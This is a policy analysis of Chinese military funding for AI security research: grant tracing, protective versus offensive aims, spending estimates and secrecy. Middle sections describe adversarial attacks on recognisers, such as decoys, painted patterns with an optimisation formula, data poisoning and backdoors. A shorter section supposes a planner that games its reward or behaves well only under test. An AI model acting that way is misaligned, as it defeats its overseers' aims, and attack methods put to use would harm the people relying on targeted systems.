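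The same thing happens in the United States. *Compact Neural Architecture Designs by Tensor Representations* is about making neural networks smaller, but it credits a DARPA program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. It would be wrong to count the paper as robustness research because of the program's name. In China, an analyst is more likely to make the opposite mistake and misjudge a grant's subject based on the paper, because a JCJQ number doesn't indicate what the grant is for.

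Comparing several papers that list the same grant number helps show what the project is about. If most papers that list 2022-JCJQ-JJ-0287 were about manipulated images, the project would very probably be about that too. If their topics ranged from image classifiers to antennas, the survey would be a by-product of the project. A paper that lists a single grant, from a military program, is also better evidence of the program's aims than one that lists seven grants from five funders.

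A JCJQ number in an acknowledgement shows that a military program paid for a project and that the authors connected the paper with it. It does not prove military use, as some critics of this kind of research point out. To show that the armed forces used the result, an analyst would need other evidence, such as a procurement notice, a test report or an internal assessment. The House Select Committee obtained evidence of this kind in one case, in papers attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering that credited a twelve-year partnership with an American professor for progress on "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment".

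The Chinese military can also use published research that it did not fund, including work supported by civilian grants. Sui and colleagues build their survey on published research, much of it from American universities and companies. One of the methods they explain comes from Yinpeng Dong, the member of the Tsinghua team with the Baidu and Microsoft fellowships. A list of CMC grants would therefore leave out much of the research that the military can draw on.

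The most serious limitation is that scientists do not publish sensitive work, so a count of papers with CMC grants gives only a minimum for the amount of work funded. The count is also biased, because university scientists need publications for their careers, while a company that protects the software of a real drone has strong reasons to keep its work secret. The published papers will lean towards surveys, general methods and public collections of photographs, even if most of the money goes to something else. They can establish that a program has paid for work on a subject, but not that it has ignored one.

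Some of the published work is also hard for foreign researchers to reach. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party notes that China has restricted foreign access to its largest academic database, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure. The database's Chinese-language papers are the most likely to give a program's proper name next to the grant number, so researchers searching from abroad will find fewer grants and misidentify more of those they find.

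## Is the research meant to protect China's own AI or to defeat an opponent's?

The published research topics that bear on AI security are mostly about keeping Chinese systems working. Chinese military writers also discuss how to deceive an opponent's AI, and basic research on why models fail can serve either purpose. Public remarks from the top of the Science and Technology Commission don't show which purpose is intended. *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024) reports that Liu Guozhi, while he directed the commission, called military AI a rare strategic opportunity and wanted to speed up its development. That is a reason to fund military AI in general, whether to protect China's systems, deceive an opponent's, or both.

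### Worries about China's own systems

The fullest evidence for the view that the research is meant to protect China's own AI comes from *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study (Bresnick 2024). Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The rest were by writers with other affiliations or none listed.

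Many of these experts did not trust the technology. They wrote that adversarial examples can fool neural networks, that an opponent could contaminate training data, and that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. But deception was only one worry among several, and perhaps not the biggest. In Bresnick's table of examples, eight entries concern models whose reasoning people cannot follow, and only two concern robustness and security. (The table illustrates the concerns and does not count papers, so the difference is only a hint.)

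Data was another problem. Researchers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so much of its training data has to come from exercises and simulations. Some experts doubted that even a real war would help, because the enemy's deceptions would make battle data hard to label. For example, if a crew mistook an inflatable decoy for a missile launcher and reported destroying it, the picture could be labeled "launcher" in the training set, and a model trained on it could learn to identify decoys as launchers.

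Bresnick warns that the authors may not know about classified work, and he doesn't claim that they influence policy. He also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, though an author who recommends better testing may simply want money for a test facility. The search terms paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". People who write about nuclear deterrence usually write about risk, so the sample probably contains more worry than Chinese military AI research as a whole.

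Newer evidence suggests that the worries have lasted. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the PLA Daily, the CMC's own newspaper. Articles linking AI to training data or data quality rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Total AI coverage grew more slowly, from 967 articles in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, so the share discussing data roughly tripled, from 0.9 to 3.1 percent. One warning was that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets.

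Lim's keyword counts confirm what Bresnick says about the concern over data but do not test the rest of his account. Lim points out that such counts can show only what the institution is willing to print, not what officers privately think. He found newspaper articles on fabricated reports and on bad training data, but none on whether officers frightened by the purges are feeding false readiness figures to military AI.

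Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) go somewhat further than Bresnick could. Their RAND paper, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize major obstacles to using AI. It adds that using AI might create weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. This possibility has drawn attention in Taiwan, where an article in the navy's journal, *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (2026), discusses interfering with the PLA's AI wargaming and lists "Counter-AI" as a keyword. The PLA uses wargaming and planning software partly to make up for its lack of combat experience, according to FPRI (2025), an American think tank. Deceiving a model used for this could therefore hurt the PLA where it is already weak.

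### Plans to deceive the opponent's AI

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) provides the best evidence for the offensive reading. It describes a PLA concept called "counter-AI warfare", in which the opponent's AI is a set of targets. In May 2025, writers in the PLA Daily divided the targets into data, algorithms and computing power and recommended attacking all three at once. A force can corrupt the data by using coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar and heat signature of another. It can attack the algorithms with inputs crafted to exploit their weak spots. To attack computing power, it can bomb data centers or fill the area with electromagnetic noise that the opponent's machines have to process. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists backdoors and adversarial attacks.

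The PLA has practised some of this. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, the Red Force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue Force's AI-assisted targeting picked the decoys, and Blue revealed the position of its own guns by firing at them. It lost more than half its fire units. The PLA has a clear motive for this training. Lyle Goldstein, an American analyst, told the South China Morning Post that the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones were wake-up calls for the PLA.

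All this is strong evidence that the PLA wants to deceive foreign AI, but weak evidence that CMC research grants pay for it. Decoy guns and radio noise can be made without any new theory of neural networks, and Chinese companies already sell inflatable radar vehicles and camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor. Some of Defense One's examples of the PLA applying these ideas even support the protective reading, because they show the Chinese side learning not to be fooled. In August 2023 a drone regiment added fake targets to its drills so that its pilots would learn to spot them. A 2024 study is about underwater drones that recognize and ignore acoustic decoys.

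### Why a defense needs a good attack

Military authors often treat protecting China's own AI and defeating an opponent's as a pair. A July 2021 PLA Daily article (81.cn, 2021) describes unmanned and counter-unmanned operations as interdependent, each serving as attack and defense against the other. 裴 and 石 (2026), of China's National Defense University, expect a spiral between "spear and shield" in which the contest between algorithms becomes more important. *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略* (Fang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), which covers the related subject of cyberattacks that use AI, recommends both guarding against the threat and building equivalent capabilities.

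The pairing has a technical reason. Nobody can measure a defense against manipulated pictures without manipulating some. Suppose a team tests a classifier on 1,000 pictures that it normally labels correctly, and a simple attack makes it mislabel 100 of them. Its accuracy under attack appears to be 90 percent. Then a colleague writes a better attack that succeeds on those 100 and on 300 others, and the figure falls to 60 percent, although the classifier is the same as before. If $r$ is the classifier's robust accuracy against every permitted change, and $r_A$ its accuracy against the attacks in a set $A$, then

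$$r \le r_A$$

and adding attacks to $A$ can only lower $r_A$ or leave it where it was. So a team that wants an honest figure has to write the strongest attack it can, and at the end of the project it owns a working attack as well as a defense. Attacks of this kind often carry over to other models that learned from similar pictures, including models the team has never seen.

Studying attacks and defenses together is not specific to military research. *针对深度学习模型的对抗性攻击与防御* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) surveys both, and its funding note lists only civilian grants. A paper about attacks is therefore poor evidence that its funder has offensive aims.

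The PLA's purchases also mix protection and attack. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that produces deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of people, from source material in at least ten languages. Another was for a system to detect deepfakes, with four detection models and three sets of test data. A third was for AI that measures how well encryption resists attack, probably including MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Such a tool could find weak encryption in China's own networks or help to read old Japanese messages. These requests are for purchases, not research grants. Probasco and colleagues did not count them by task, so the study cannot show whether protection or attack gets more money.

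Research that protects China's AI can also help it attack an opponent. One of the requests was for better recognition of camouflaged people. A Chinese AI system that recognizes them is harder to deceive, and it also helps a weapon find someone who is hiding. Similarly, the 2018 field-fund topic on reconstructing an enemy's command network needs a method that is robust to false or missing data, and its purpose is to locate the enemy's headquarters.

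### Where the two kinds of work separate

Attack and defense research are hardest to tell apart in theoretical work on public photographs. The differences become clearer as the work gets closer to equipment, starting with the choice of target. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, describe adversarial attacks as techniques that analyze the parameters of a neural network. A Chinese team already has the parameters of its own recognition system, but to study an American one it would need a captured drone, stolen files, or a substitute trained to behave similarly. A project that spends money on imitating a foreign sensor is probably not meant to protect a Chinese one, although the PLA might also build such a copy for its own troops to train against.

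Physical trials are the next difference. A defender can learn a lot from altered image files. An attacker needs a pattern that still works after someone has painted it on a truck, in rain, at dusk and from an angle nobody planned for. If $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ the truck, $y$ its correct label and $t$ a way of seeing the painted truck (a distance, an angle, a kind of light), the attacker looks for

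$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L\big(f(t(x,\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

where $L$ is again the size of the error of the classifier $f$. The team averages over views because it can't choose where the drone will be. The average has to be very good, too. Suppose a pattern hides the truck in 90 percent of video frames, and one correct detection is enough to give the truck away. Over ten independent frames, it stays hidden only about 35 percent of the time ($0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$). For a 90 percent chance, the pattern has to work in almost 99 percent of frames. Real frames from one flight resemble each other, so the penalty is smaller in practice, but a serious attacker would still have to test paint on vehicles outdoors. A defender may run the same trial. What matters is whether the team then retrains its own recognizer or improves the paint.

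The clearest sign of the research's purpose is the finished product. The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues studied include requests for face-recognition systems with "anti-spoofing features" and systems for "liveness" detection, which check that a living person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. These systems protect a learned model from a known trick, probably at the gate of a base, and aren't needed to deceive a foreign army. A coating that makes a tank look like a bus to a foreign camera would be equally clear evidence that the research was meant to defeat an opponent's AI.

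By these standards, most of the published topics that can be classified are protective. The swarm laboratory's topic on jamming is meant to keep Chinese robots working. The 2022 topic on reading encryption keys from a chip's power use involves real attacks, but the team must deliver a chip module that resists them. The topics on finding undisclosed software and hardware flaws could serve protection or attack, since knowing about a flaw can help a product's owner repair it or an intruder exploit it.

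The sorting of the 325 topics does not show that the two CMC bodies spend more on protection, because the rule covered only protection and reliability. A topic on fooling foreign recognizers would have counted as "neither". A call could describe such work as camouflage or jamming, without mentioning AI. Officials also have a reason to classify a project against a particular foreign system, because the system's owner could change it after reading the call.

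### Do the programs cover models with unintended goals?

A model can also fail without an attacker or a broken part, because it learned to pursue something its makers did not want. For example, engineers might train a planning program in simulation, giving it points for winning battles and taking points away for every drone it loses. If the penalty is too high, the program may learn to keep its drones on the ground because that earns the best score. A more capable system might behave well in every test and then pursue a different aim once it is in use.

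None of the 27 topics that touch on AI security or reliability has a stated requirement to address this problem. The 2018 topic on planning by reinforcement learning comes closest, because its network learns from a score and has to justify its plans. A justification might expose the planner that never takes off. But the topic does not require a check that the network is pursuing the commander's aim, and a program can give a plausible reason for a plan it chose on other grounds.

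The answer is unknown for the restricted topics. Many of the research directions in the Basic Strengthening Program's technical-field fund are not open, and they could include work on unintended goals.

Some Chinese military experts in Bresnick's sample wrote that people may not be able to control AI systems completely, and that losing control could escalate a conflict. Articles in the PLA Daily usually propose human authority as the remedy. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly leave the final decision or the responsibility with a human commander. That rule matters, but it doesn't help the commander tell whether a plan serves his aim. Training may help a little. According to Defense One, writers in the newspaper recommended wargames in April 2025 in which officers practise spotting and overriding bad advice from a machine.

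The counter-AI concept contains a version of the same problem. One of its proposed attacks is to disrupt the "reward" signals of an opponent's AI so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. This could work only on a system that still uses such a signal in the field. The proposal shows that PLA writers understand that a machine can pursue the wrong goal, at least when they cause the error in an opponent's system.

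### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

A grant's title rarely contains the information that matters. The full technical requirements, the test report and the next contract would be much more useful:

| Evidence | Mainly protection | Mainly deception of foreign AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that the team attacks | One that Chinese forces use or plan to use | A foreign system or an imitation of one | One of each |
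| Figure that decides acceptance | Accuracy of the Chinese model under attack | Share of foreign-type models fooled | A separate figure for each |
| Product | A hardened model or a test procedure | A pattern, coating, decoy or signal | A hardened model and a usable attack |
| Next customer | The maker of a Chinese drone or sensor | A camouflage or electronic-warfare unit | Customers of both kinds |

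*中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探* (王, 2025) lists both the Science and Technology Commission and the Equipment Development Department as customers of 淵亭科技, a Xiamen company that sells military language models and software for training several AI agents together. The customer list does not show whether either body required the products to withstand attack, but an acceptance test would.

Evidence from the forces themselves will be harder to get. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, let alone tell which of its models engineers have hardened. Less evidence is needed for individual grants. One page with the project's title and acceptance targets would probably be enough to show whether 2022-JCJQ-JJ-0287, the grant behind the survey of adversarial training, was meant to protect China's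 own AI or to defeat an opponent's.

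## How much is spent, and what is kept secret?

Neither the Science and Technology Commission nor the Equipment Development Department publishes a research budget, and there is no official figure for how much of their research money goes to AI or to AI security. American researchers have estimated that the Chinese military spends a few billion dollars a year on AI, but their best data cover purchases rather than research grants.

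### The defense budget

China announces a total for defense every year. *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), put it at $209 billion for 2021. The government last gave a detailed breakdown for 2017, when equipment took more than 41 percent. The 2019 defense white paper defined equipment spending to include research and testing as well as purchase, repair, transport and storage, so the grants of the two CMC bodies are probably part of equipment spending. Some may be outside the published budget, which omits several major kinds of military spending.

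The closest thing to an official research total is the 3.7 billion yuan ($557 million) that Xinhua reported in August 2016 for the first research projects on the military procurement portal. That sum includes Army and Navy projects, and Xinhua did not break it down by body or subject. It also did not say how long the projects would run, so the sum cannot be converted into an annual budget.

### What the military bought in 2020

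For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned arms makers had published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public awards of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to armed drones. A search for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", found 523 candidates. The team excluded 180, including contracts for military education that had matched the word "learning". The remaining 343 contracts were for AI or autonomy and made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

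From this the team estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems:

$$\$209\text{ billion}\times 0.41\times 0.019\approx \$1.6\text{ billion}$$

The estimate's weak point is the 1.9 percent figure, which is a share of contracts, not money, so an order for toilet seats counts as much as an order for radars. If the average AI contract were worth half as much as the average equipment contract, the estimate would fall to about $0.8 billion.

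The contracts add up to far less than the $1.6 billion estimate. Only 205 of the 343 had a price, and these averaged $240,000, for a total of about $49 million. If the other 138 cost the same on average and the buying continued at that pace all year, the total would still be only about $120 million. More than nine tenths of the estimate therefore rests on the assumption that hidden spending resembles visible spending. Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified and much of the money goes to research. That is a reasonable guess, but actual spending could be lower.

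An earlier CSET analysis, which is closer to the subject of grants, estimated that China spent no more than about 19 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) on defense-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". That ceiling covers all defense-related AI research, not just what the two CMC bodies fund. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat the two numbers as the ends of a range, from $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, but the first is a minimum for purchases and the second is a maximum for research. Both would still be correct if China had spent $3 billion on purchases and $0.5 billion on research.

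They concluded that Chinese spending was probably about the same as the American military's. Analysts estimated that in 2020 the American military spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Those ranges are wide even though the Pentagon publishes far more about its budget than China does, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI.

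None of this shows what share went to AI security. The team sorted the contracts by use, with 121 for vehicles, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, and the rest for maintenance, information warfare, training, command, target recognition or other uses. A contract to make a drone's image recogniser harder to fool would have been counted in one of these groups and not listed separately.

### Who sells AI to the military

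Four years later, CSET returned to the subject in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which examined 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. The report identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one such contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

Nearly three quarters of the 338 contractors were companies that reported no state ownership, and two thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Together, the companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned firms or the research institutions, but their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned firms. The old arms makers still won the most contracts individually, led by the military electronics group CETC with 90.

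The 2,090 notices with prices totaled $535.5 million over the two years, a tiny fraction of a defense budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues warn that their data contain no classified documents and may not be representative. The data are also missing a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. The number of notices from May to December rose by a fifth between the two years, from 1,039 to 1,249.

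The 343 contracts from 2020 and the 2,857 from 2023 and 2024 are not directly comparable. The later study used a much longer list of keywords, had a language model help with the sorting, and counted data collection and specialised chips as AI. Military AI may have boomed, but some of the difference comes from these changes in method.

The later keyword list also includes the Chinese for "adversarial training", "malicious sample" and "explainability". McFaul and colleagues were studying suppliers, so they sorted the contracts by type of seller rather than by task. In an afternoon, someone with their data could count the notices that match those three terms, but the count would cover purchases and leave out grants.

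### Why purchases cannot stand in for grants

Procurement notices record purchases by military units and arms makers. The Commission's technical-field fund works through university research offices and pays scientists to explore a question. Even a complete collection of procurement notices would therefore not include the fund's grant 2022-JCJQ-JJ-0287, which supported the survey of adversarial training.

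The two kinds of money are also hard to tell apart by recipient or amount. Universities and research institutes won 423 of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues analyzed, worth about $161,000 on average. That is little more than the 1 million yuan that a general project of the technical-field fund can receive. Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", which a buyer ordered even though it sounds like research. McFaul and colleagues write that even civilian universities' contracts had clear military applications and were not for basic research.

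Adding purchases to grants would not help either. Suppose a university gets 1 million yuan to make an image-recognition system resist patterns painted to fool it, and a naval base later spends 10 million yuan on cameras that contain the system. The purchase notice would count as 10 million yuan of AI spending, although most of the money would go on lenses, cables and installation. The notice would not show how much the base had paid for robustness, or whether it knew it was getting any.

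### Why the caps do not add up to a budget

The calls for pre-research do have sums attached, so an analyst could try adding them up. The 66 caps on the 2022 list of open topics, *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, come to 303.2 million yuan. What the funder really spent is

$$\sum_i a_i\,(1-d_i)\,c_i \;+\; H$$

where $c_i$ is the cap for topic $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if the funder made the award and 0 if it did not, $d_i$ is how far the winning price was below the cap, and $H$ is the money for restricted topics. Only the caps are public.

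If the scoring in the 2017 review rules still applied, bidders had a reason to go below the cap, since a price 20 percent below it earned the maximum bonus. Some topics may also have had no winner. Under those rules, a bid fails if it scores below 60 out of 100 at the review meeting or more than 20 points below the best bid. If every winner bid 20 percent below the cap and a tenth of the money went unawarded, the open topics would have cost about 218 million yuan.

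The classified topics affect the total much more. The PLA Navy's *海军发布2017年装备预研创新项目指南* (2017) lists 31 open topics and 38 classified ones, and few other calls give both numbers. If the 2022 list had the same ratio, and its classified topics had the same funding caps as the open ones, the caps would total about 675 million yuan. In the technical-field fund's call, only 19 of the 403 directions were open, and with that ratio the total would be about 6.4 billion yuan. There is no good way to choose between these assumptions.

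The funding cap applies to each project in the 2018 field-fund call, but to the whole topic on the 2022 list. A 2018 topic with three awards can therefore cost three times the cap, while the two winners of a 2022 topic on cathodes for microwave tubes have to share up to 6 million yuan. The money also covers two or three years of work, so the annual cost is at most about half the total.

### What is missing at each stage

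| Stage | What outsiders can sometimes find | What they normally cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Open topics, with targets and sometimes caps | Restricted topics, and often how many there are |
| Award | A grant number in a paper or a staff profile | A full list of winners |
| Payment | The cap | The agreed price and the money paid |
| Evaluation | Blank score sheets from 2017 | Scores, comments and the results of final tests |
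| Results | Papers and patents | Internal reports, code and failed attempts |
| Use by the forces | Notices for the purchase of finished products | Whether a product contains the funded method |

Secrecy seems to be heaviest at the start of procurement. The 2020 records include 5,620 "requirements", in which buyers describe a technology they lack, and 52 percent of these were confidential or secret, compared with about 12 percent of contract awards. A list of requirements would show an opponent what the military can't yet do, so officials have more reason to hide it than the price of a drone. Chinese companies don't necessarily see these lists either. To read the Navy's 38 classified topics, a bidder had to follow the portal's procedure for secret material and visit one of its offices in six cities.

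Under the 2017 rules, the Department's bureau announces the provisional winners through the same channel it used for the call. If a call reaches scientists through their research offices, the result presumably does too, and nobody else hears of it. The expert reviewers promise in writing not to disclose anything about the review, including the scores and discussion. The bureau keeps all the paperwork, so its archive probably has a complete record.

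For AI security, the most serious gap is the results of final tests. A paper can show that a team worked on adversarial training, but the useful number is how often the finished recogniser failed against a competent attacker, and that is not public for any project of either body.

It is almost as hard to establish whether the forces adopted the work. Probasco and colleagues could not tell from the procurement requests they studied whether the proposals had produced anything that worked and that the PLA adopted. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so many were probably experiments that the buyers thought might well fail.

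### Shrinking access since 2023

Foreign researchers have also lost access to material that used to be public. Bloomberg (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that China's internet regulator told data companies in March 2023 to restrict what overseas users could see. That same month, foreign subscribers to the academic database China National Knowledge Infrastructure, including CSET, received notice of upcoming restrictions. In a TIME (2023) essay, CSET researchers listed contracts, patents, conference papers, dissertations and statistics among the losses.

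The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that accounts outside China could no longer download certain master's theses, and that from April the company database Qichacha asked for a Chinese phone number. American government agencies had relied on Qichacha for reports on China's space program, and readers could no longer easily check those reports.

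Procurement records have also become harder to check. Probasco and colleagues note that the requests they studied, from 2023 and 2024, are no longer online, and partly for that reason they did not cite individual documents. Other researchers therefore have to ask them for the evidence. Researchers can still get some records, however. In April 2026, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quoted a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek's language models.

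Nothing in the record suggests that officials imposed these restrictions to hide work on AI security. The Journal's sources said that American think-tank reports had alarmed senior officials, including one about the Chinese military's access to American-designed AI chips. That is a military motive, but it concerns supply chains and sanctions. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reported that the financial data company Wind had cut foreign users off from company ownership records and from figures on home and land sales in some cities, which are unrelated to AI security. The CSET researchers in TIME thought that the party mainly wanted to control what foreigners say about China.

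Some of the blocking may not be deliberate. In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 countries. More than half did not load, but only about 10 percent showed clear signs of blocking foreigners. Most of the other failures seemed to come from slow networks and badly connected servers. If a foreign analyst can't open a procurement page, the cause may therefore be deliberate blocking, a poor connection or the removal of a tender after it closed.

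The idea also does not fit the dates, because secrecy in military research calls is older than the restrictions on databases. The Navy classified more than half of its topics in 2017, and most directions in the technical-field fund were already restricted in the call that a university guide summarised in 2022. This secrecy would continue if China lifted the database restrictions.

### How open are comparable programs?

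The closest American counterpart is SABER, which DARPA described in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The program is to build a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, for existing AI-controlled ground vehicles and aircraft. The announcement names the program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, and gives a 24-month schedule and the deadlines for proposals. In it, Bastian admits that nobody had a well-developed way to assess the AI systems already on the battlefield for weaknesses. No one at either CMC body has said anything so specific in public.

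AI Forge, a joint program of DARPA and the US National Science Foundation, supports earlier-stage research at universities. The NSF lists its subjects as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and adversarial robustness. A non-profit will run a forum of companies, universities and agencies that chooses the projects. The research problems come from a public report. Neither program's announcement includes a budget, but the Pentagon's annual request to Congress gives amounts for DARPA's unclassified programs. The two CMC bodies do not publish equivalent figures.

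China can be just as open when the funder is civilian. The National Natural Science Foundation issued a 2026 call for research on explainable and general AI that lists poor robustness among the basic problems of deep learning. The call includes the application dates, the rules and a telephone number. It planned about five three-year grants of 2 million yuan each and about four of 3 to 5 million each. These add up to 22 to 30 million yuan, whereas the military lists don't allow a meaningful total.

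Because the call is so complete, readers can also see that none of its eleven research directions is about defending a model from an attacker. The closest is on "world models", which predict how a scene will develop, and covers robust planning and safe decisions in rare situations. So even a funder that counts poor robustness among the basic problems may spend little on adversarial robustness. The same could be true of a military program with "trustworthy AI" in its title, but outsiders couldn't check.

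China and the United States differ less in how they handle test results. American defense programs classify results too, and SABER's are obvious candidates, because either country could exploit a list of the patterns that fool one of the other's drones. Chinese military calls for proposals also vary in how much they disclose. In 2017 the Chinese Navy gave a contact name and telephone number for each of its 31 open topics but no funding caps, while the 2022 list has caps but no named issuer. The two countries differ more in what they disclose about the programs themselves. An American taxpayer can learn that SABER exists, what it is for and who runs it, whereas a Chinese scientist without the right clearance may not know that a similar program is accepting proposals.
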